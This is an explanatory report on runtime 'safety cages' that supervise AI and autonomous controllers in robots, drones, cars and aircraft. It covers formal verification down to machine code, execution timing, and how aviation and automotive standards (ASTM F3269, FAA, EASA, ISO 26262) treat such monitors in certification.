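A correct rule can still fail when it is written as a program. Suppose a cage stores a car's speed in millimetres per second and squares it to calculate the stopping distance, using signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The square of the speed passes that limit above about 167 km/h, and on many computers the result then becomes negative. The cage would calculate a negative stopping distance and accept every command, and tests at normal speeds would not reveal the error.

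Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, rule out such errors by extending the proof from the model all the way to the machine code. Their example is a small robot that must not hit anything in a corridor. It may drive at any speed up to V if

d ≥ εV

where d is the distance to the obstacle and ε is the longest time between two checks. Otherwise it must stop. With a top speed of 25 cm/s and checks at most 0.22 s apart, the robot may drive only while it is at least 5.5 cm from the obstacle.

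The method has four steps:

1. Engineers prove in a theorem prover that the model of the robot is safe.
2. The software generates a cage from the model, using ModelPlex monitors, and proves that the cage is safe too.
3. It replaces each exact number with a pair of 32-bit whole numbers that have the true value between them. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown, and the robot stops unless the result is true.
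4. A compiler that has its own correctness proof translates the cage into machine code.

The result is a theorem about the program on the robot's processor. Under this theorem, the robot is safe as long as the program reports no mismatch between the model and the measurements. In the speed example, the third step would detect the overflow and treat the stopping distance as possibly infinite, so the cage would block the command.

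Several things remain outside this proof:

- **Sensors and actuators.** The proof assumes that the software connecting them to the cage works correctly and that the readings are exact. The robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time.
- **Timing.** The program checks afterwards whether a cycle took longer than ε. If it did, the safety guarantee no longer applies.
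- **Isolation.** The primary controller must not be able to overwrite the cage's memory.
- **The proof tools.** Bohrer and colleagues used three theorem provers and translated some definitions between them by hand. They also relied on arithmetic solvers without checking their results.

In tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle, and a deliberately faulty controller sped it up as it got close. The cage took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. The proof did not cover errors in the sensor and motors, so the team kept a margin of roughly 3 cm for them. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work put the method on a new mathematical foundation that supports a wider range of models.

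A less ambitious approach checks each generated program separately. NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, and a compiler turns them into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built in just under a year, that tries to prove that each monitor's C code gives the same outputs as the Copilot original for all possible inputs.

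The tool found several errors in the compiler. In one, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0. A cage that applied this function to a gap's rate of change could treat a steady gap as a growing one.

The tool also checks for overflow. For the calculation x + 42 in 32-bit numbers, it adds the condition that x must be small enough for the sum to fit. The paper says x must be below 2³¹ − 32, which appears to be a slip, because ten of the values this allows would overflow. The correct limit is 2³¹ − 42. Such mistakes are easy to make when working by hand, and a computer can check the limits exactly.

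### Finishing in time

None of these proofs helps if the cage responds too late. Suppose a drone flies at 2 m/s towards a virtual fence, needs 0.5 m to stop, and has a cage that checks its position every 0.1 s. It covers 0.2 m between checks, so the cage must intervene within 0.7 m of the fence. A drone just outside this margin at one check will be just over 0.5 m from the fence at the next and can still stop. If the second check takes an extra 0.1 s, the drone crosses the fence by almost 0.2 m.

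Engineers therefore need the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program could take on that computer for any input. The longest time measured in tests is not enough, because the program might take longer with another input or when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory.

Programs that share a processor also delay each other. A classic rule, which applies when the tasks that run most often have the highest priority, is that every task will meet its deadline if

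C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 0.69

where C is a task's worst-case execution time and T is the time between its starts. Suppose a cage needs 10 ms every 50 ms, a planner 60 ms every 200 ms, and a data recorder 100 ms every second. The sum is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, so all three will finish on time. If the cage sometimes needs 20 ms, the sum rises to 0.8, and the rule no longer guarantees anything.

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes two kinds of enforcer. A "logical enforcer" checks whether a command is safe. A "temporal enforcer" handles tasks that run too long. The operating system gives each task a time budget, which stops a slow task from delaying the others. Just before a task's budget runs out, the temporal enforcer sends a simple safe command, such as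 telling a drone to hover.

The engineers also have to decide what to do when the slow task finishes. Its command is based on old sensor data, so carrying it out could be dangerous.

The team tested the logical and temporal enforcers on a small drone that a person flew with a game controller inside a virtual fence. The logical enforcer checked each command with Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical formulas. The team stored earlier results to speed up the checks but never found a guaranteed limit on how long a check could take. When Z3 took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover before the deadline passed, which kept it inside the fence. VeriPhy, by contrast, detects a missed deadline only afterwards.

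### Why adaptive simulation is hard to time

A simulation with fixed time steps always does a similar amount of work. Simulating four seconds of braking in 10 ms steps takes 400 steps. If each step takes at most 20 microseconds, the whole simulation takes at most 8 ms.

Many standard solvers instead choose the step size as they go. They estimate the error of each step, and if it is too large, they discard the step and try a smaller one. This saves time when the motion is smooth, but the number of steps now depends on the state of the machine. In a common approximation, the error of a step of length h is Chᵖ⁺¹, where p is the order of the method and C measures how abruptly the motion changes. Keeping the error at a tolerance δ over a horizon T then takes about

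N = T (C/δ)^(1/(p+1))

steps. For a fourth-order method, making C 100,000 times as large multiplies the number of steps by ten. To bound the running time, engineers would need the largest C for every state the cage might simulate. If the motion changes suddenly, as when a wheel hits a kerb, the formula no longer applies, and the solver may shrink its steps until it reaches a preset minimum. A cage with such a solver could therefore be slowest when a car starts to skid or hits something, which is when a quick answer matters most.

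Fixed steps make the simulation's running time easy to bound, but engineers have to show that the steps are small enough to be accurate everywhere. Another option is to limit the number of steps, as shielding does, and refuse the command if the simulation does not finish.

### Is a cage easier to verify than its controller?

The usual argument for cages is that they are simpler than the controllers they supervise. A cage's proof need not depend on how its controller works, but the cage itself may still be complex.

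The argument is strongest for cages with an explicit envelope. The corridor robot's rule needs one multiplication and one comparison. Copilot's C code has no loops or recursion, which also makes its running time much easier to bound. Even so, the safety proofs for the VeriPhy examples had around 200,000 steps, most of which the software generated.

An online simulator weakens the argument because the cage then contains equations of motion, a numerical solver and often a map or a forecast of what other road users will do. Even the drone's logical enforcer, which checked only a simple fence, needed a second enforcer to supervise it because it used Z3.

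Such a cage can still be easier to verify than a neural network, because engineers can write down what a correct simulation should compute, while nobody can define good driving as precisely. As in Black-Box Simplex, the engineers can also leave the difficult search outside the part they have to trust. Bohrer and colleagues applied the same principle to their proofs, using a large program to search for a proof and a smaller one, itself proved correct, to recheck it. Rechecking the robot example took 6.5 seconds.

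The advantage mostly disappears when the simulator is a learned world model, because nobody has defined what its latent state should contain. It is also smaller when the cage gets its list of obstacles from a neural network. The safety argument then no longer depends on the learned planner being right, but it still depends on the learned perception system.

### The evidence for each system

In the table below, "assumed" means the safety argument takes the claim for granted. "Not reported" means the publications discussed here give no evidence for the claim, although the developers may have some. This matters most for Auto GCAS, because the military and its contractors do not publish all their test records.

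Auto GCAS has by far the best record in service but no published proof of its logic or code. VeriPhy has the most complete proof, but that proof is for a robot that moves at 25 cm/s. No system has strong published evidence for all six claims.

| System | Logic | Model | Code | Timing | Inputs | Whole system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto GCAS | Flight tests | Flight tests | Not reported | Not reported | Checked in operation | Service record |
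| Shielding | Paper proof | Assumed | Not reported | Average measured | Assumed | Simulation |
| gatekeeper | Paper proof | Assumed | Not reported | Average measured | Assumed | Simulation |
| Black-Box Simplex | Paper proof | Assumed | Not reported | Measured, fallback if late | Assumed exact or within bounds | Simulation |
| Fail-safe planning on the BMW | Paper proof | Vehicle tests | Not reported | Measured | Vehicle tests, partly simulated | Vehicle tests |
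| ModelPlex with VeriPhy | Machine-checked proof | Checked in operation | Machine-checked proof | Checked afterwards | Assumed | Small-robot tests |
| Drone enforcers with Z3 | Automated solver | Laboratory flights | Verified timer only | Timer with fallback | Not reported | Laboratory flights |
| Asmeta enforcer | Model checking | Not reported | Runs the checked model | Average measured | Simulated, one related crash | Simulation |
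| Hybrid-automaton enforcer | Proof sketch | Assumed | Not reported | Average measured | Assumed | One simulated run |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Staged tests | Low-speed vehicle tests | Not reported | Not reported | Checked in operation | Staged tests |
| Latent safety filter | Robot tests | Robot tests | Not reported | Measured | Robot tests | Robot tests |

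## What do certification rules ask of a safety cage?

A regulator often has to decide whether the evidence for a machine's safety is good enough before it carries passengers or shares a road. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes certification as a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable, not a guarantee that the system is safe.

A developer who uses a safety cage gives the regulator strong evidence about the monitor, the switch and the backup policy, and asks the regulator to accept weaker evidence about the AI in return. Aviation has the most detailed written description of this arrangement, but its regulators have been cautious about accepting it.

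### One failure in a billion flight hours

Official guidance on the safety rule for large aircraft, known as 25.1309, derives the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from accident history. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

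(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the required failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate the three billion failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence. A major software update could make much of that evidence irrelevant.

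A cage makes a very low failure rate easier to demonstrate. Suppose an AI autopilot proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the cage fails to stop one in a million of those commands. The combined system would then have one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The developer could support the autopilot's figure with about 3,000 hours of flight without a dangerous command, and the cage's figure with proofs and targeted tests.

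However, this calculation holds only if the two fail independently. If one in 1,000 dangerous commands has a cause that also disables the cage, such as a faulty airspeed sensor, the rate rises to about one in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the target.

In practice, regulators assign each function a design assurance level instead of expecting developers to measure such tiny failure rates for software. The levels run from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety), and levels closer to A require more rigorous development and checking.

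### ASTM's standard for aircraft

The most specific document on safety cages is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, a voluntary standard from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and approved the current one, which it still lists as active, in July 2021. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but suggests that it may also apply to parts of manned ones.

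The AI, or any other function without the usual evidence, can remain "unassured", but every part of the cage around it needs evidence, including the component that checks incoming data. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues who contributed to the standard, explains that if the AI performs a function that would normally need assurance level A, the whole cage needs level A. The evidence must therefore meet the same level, but for a part of the system that is hopefully simpler.

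The designer must also work out the cage's coverage, which the standard defines as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one backup policy both work. Suppose a drone's monitor works only in daylight, and its backup policy can stop the drone only from 15 m/s or less. The drone may then use its AI autopilot only in daylight and at 15 m/s or less.

Several other requirements correspond to problems with the cages described earlier:

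- **Timing.** The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- **Two boundaries.** The cage must intervene at an inner boundary, early enough that the aircraft never crosses an outer one. Crossing the outer boundary counts as a failure of the cage.
- **Failures of the cage.** The system must detect and handle faults in the cage's own components.

The standard only recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against chatter. Auto GCAS's designers had the opposite priorities and ranked avoiding harm and nuisance above preventing collisions.

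The backup policy must also be assured, so a neural network that usually works would not qualify on that basis alone. A Black-Box Simplex design might still comply if the designer treated the stored command sequence, which the cage has already checked, as the backup. The standard does not discuss this case.

### What the standard requires of a simulation model

If the monitor contains a model that predicts the aircraft's motion, ASTM's general requirement for the monitor also covers the model, so the developer has to build and check both to the same assurance level. The standard has no separate rule for validating the model, and it does not specify how closely a simulated recovery must match a real one or how many test flights are needed to show that it does.

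This omission is serious for cages that rely on simulation, because code without bugs can still use the wrong braking force. The requirement to keep the aircraft within its outer boundary implies that the prediction must be good enough, but the developer and regulator have to agree on what evidence would show that.

The standard does require a different kind of model check, in which the cage uses known models of behaviour to test whether its incoming data are consistent with one another. If the measured speed and position do not match, for instance, a sensor may be faulty. This resembles a model validity monitor, except that it treats a mismatch as a sign of bad data rather than a bad model. When a car brakes less than predicted, the model may be wrong even though the speed sensor is working.

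### How far the FAA accepts the trade

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024 as a plan rather than a rule. The binding regulations require each aircraft system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these regulations to be adequate for AI that does not change after training, but says the existing methods for showing compliance are inadequate.

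The roadmap lists run-time assurance as a research topic with three open questions:

1. Did the designers get the "evaluation model" right?
2. If the backup system can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time?
3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

The second question is easy to answer for many machines. A drone that only hovers may be safe, but it cannot deliver anything. The other two concern the run-time model and the backup policy, which are the hardest parts of a simulation-based cage to validate. The FAA planned to complete a study by the end of 2025 on using a digital twin to monitor AI in operation.

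In the meantime, the FAA wants developers to gain experience with lower-risk uses. It suggests that level D may be enough for a system on a small drone even if its failure could lead to loss of control. Under the rule Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a cage around that system would also need only level D.

### EASA's narrower version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows developers to monitor an AI's output and switch to a traditional backup. However, under its Concept Paper of March 2024 (Issue 02), such a cage can make up for gaps in only two kinds of evidence: how well people can understand the AI's output, and how rigorously the developer trained and tested it. It cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in protection against cyberattacks. EASA may also require the cage to be independent of the AI.

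EASA would initially accept no AI components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and would not let developers reduce the assurance level of parts within an AI component. It plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience. The ASTM standard, by contrast, would allow an unassured AI to perform a level A function inside a level A cage.

The Concept Paper is guidance, but binding rules may follow. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

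EASA also applies the idea behind the trade to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. In a September 2026 conference paper, it states that a tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks all of its output (EASA, 2026). If people rely on unchecked output for safety, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk.

### Assuring the AI itself

Another approach is to develop better evidence for the AI, which would make a cage less important. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for this, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE announced a public consultation on it in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and a presentation from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a follow-up report on reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027.

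*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies this approach to an AI system at the highest assurance level. It uses "Overarching Properties", which the FAA describes as three things to show about a system: its designers intended the right behaviour, it behaves as intended, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers the third the hardest to show for AI. A cage could provide some of the evidence for it, so the two approaches are compatible.

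### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software, rates safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers divide a requirement between components. A monitor can take on a D-rated requirement in full, so that the driving function needs only ordinary quality management, if the two are sufficiently independent. If both rely on the same camera, for example, they may not be independent enough.

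ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a perception system fails to recognise a person lying in the road. Engineers therefore have to justify a cage's envelope and run-time model as well as show that its software has no faults. Aslam and colleagues object that both standards presuppose complete and well-defined requirements, although nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what every pedestrian looks like.

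Two newer documents address parts of this problem. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of both standards to AI components. UL 4600 requires a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) but leaves the design to the developer. A developer could therefore base the argument on a cage but would have to defend the cage's assumptions, including those in any simulation.

The fallback has to match the hazard. Aslam and colleagues interpret ISO 26262 as requiring highly automated vehicles to keep operating safely after a component fails. More precisely, the hazard analysis for each vehicle determines whether it must keep operating. A slow delivery robot may only need to stop, while a car in a fast lane may have to reach the hard shoulder first.

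### Industrial machines and digital twins

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes possible designs for using AI in industrial safety systems, including one in which a conventional system supervises the AI. It is a technical report and sets no requirements. A more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has been in development.

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has a recommended practice specifically for digital twins, DNV-RP-A204, which covers the quality of a twin's data and computational models. It is therefore more relevant to a run-time model than most AI standards are. However, a twin that is accurate enough to schedule maintenance may not be accurate enough to determine when a machine must brake.

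The table below shows the legal status of the main documents. A voluntary standard can still matter if a regulator accepts it as a way to comply with the law or a customer requires it in a contract.

| Document | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Binding law |
| ASTM F3269-21 | July 2021 | Voluntary standard |
| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Plan |
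| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications | November 2025 | Proposal |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft from August 2025 | Draft voluntary standard |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Voluntary specification |
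| UL 4600 | First edition, 2020 | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Technical report |
| DNV-RP-A204 | First edition, 2020 | Voluntary recommended practice |

### Has a cage ever won approval for an AI?

None of the examples that accompany the ASTM standard is a civil product that a regulator approved because of its safety cage. One is Auto GCAS, a military system with a human pilot as the primary controller. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three others: a design for a learning autopilot with a pilot as second backup, an experimental aircraft with a neural network in its controller, and a feasibility study of cargo drones. In the cargo study, the cage ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated area.

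The closest example on the road may be Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT. German authorities approved it in 2021 under UN Regulation 157, which is binding in the countries that apply it. The regulation requires the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over when asked. The approval shows that a regulator can require a fallback before approving a system, but it does not show that the regulator accepted less evidence about the driving software in exchange.

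### Approval after an update

Developers may want to retrain an AI every few weeks, far more often than a full certification can be repeated. One aim of the ASTM standard is therefore to let them upgrade the caged function with as little change to the certification as possible. The FAA's roadmap is stricter and requires each new version of a trained AI to go through safety assurance. The two would be compatible if the FAA accepted an unchanged cage as most of the evidence for the new version, but the roadmap contains no such commitment.

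The safety proof by Wan and colleagues holds even if someone replaces the AI mid-run. But the new AI might complete fewer tasks or trigger the backup far more often, so developers would still need to test its performance. They would also have to check that the cage still covers it. For example, a backup policy that works only up to 15 m/s would not cover a new autopilot that flies the drone at 18 m/s.

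The run-time model is part of the cage, so under the ASTM standard a new version of the model needs the same level of assurance as the old one. The designer also has to recalculate the coverage if the change affects it. A model that keeps adjusting itself in service would be particularly hard to approve. The FAA regards AI that learns in operation as a research problem, because nobody can assess each version before use, and suggests it may need new regulations such as recurrent certification.

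Fisher and colleagues propose that machines check their own certification during operation. The machine would carry a "safety model", which records the limits and assumptions behind its approval, and a "self model", which describes its components and how they should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the machine could detect the fault, ignore the sensor and notify an operator. A loss of calibration would be harder to detect in a sensor that still reports on time.

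Fisher and colleagues do not expect a machine capable of "self-certification" to renew its own approval. Suppose a regulator has approved a car on the assumption that it can brake at 5 m/s², but the car measures only 4 m/s² during a hard stop. The car could detect that it is outside its certified limits, slow down and request a repair. Engineers and the regulator would still have to decide whether it may keep driving with the weaker brakes.
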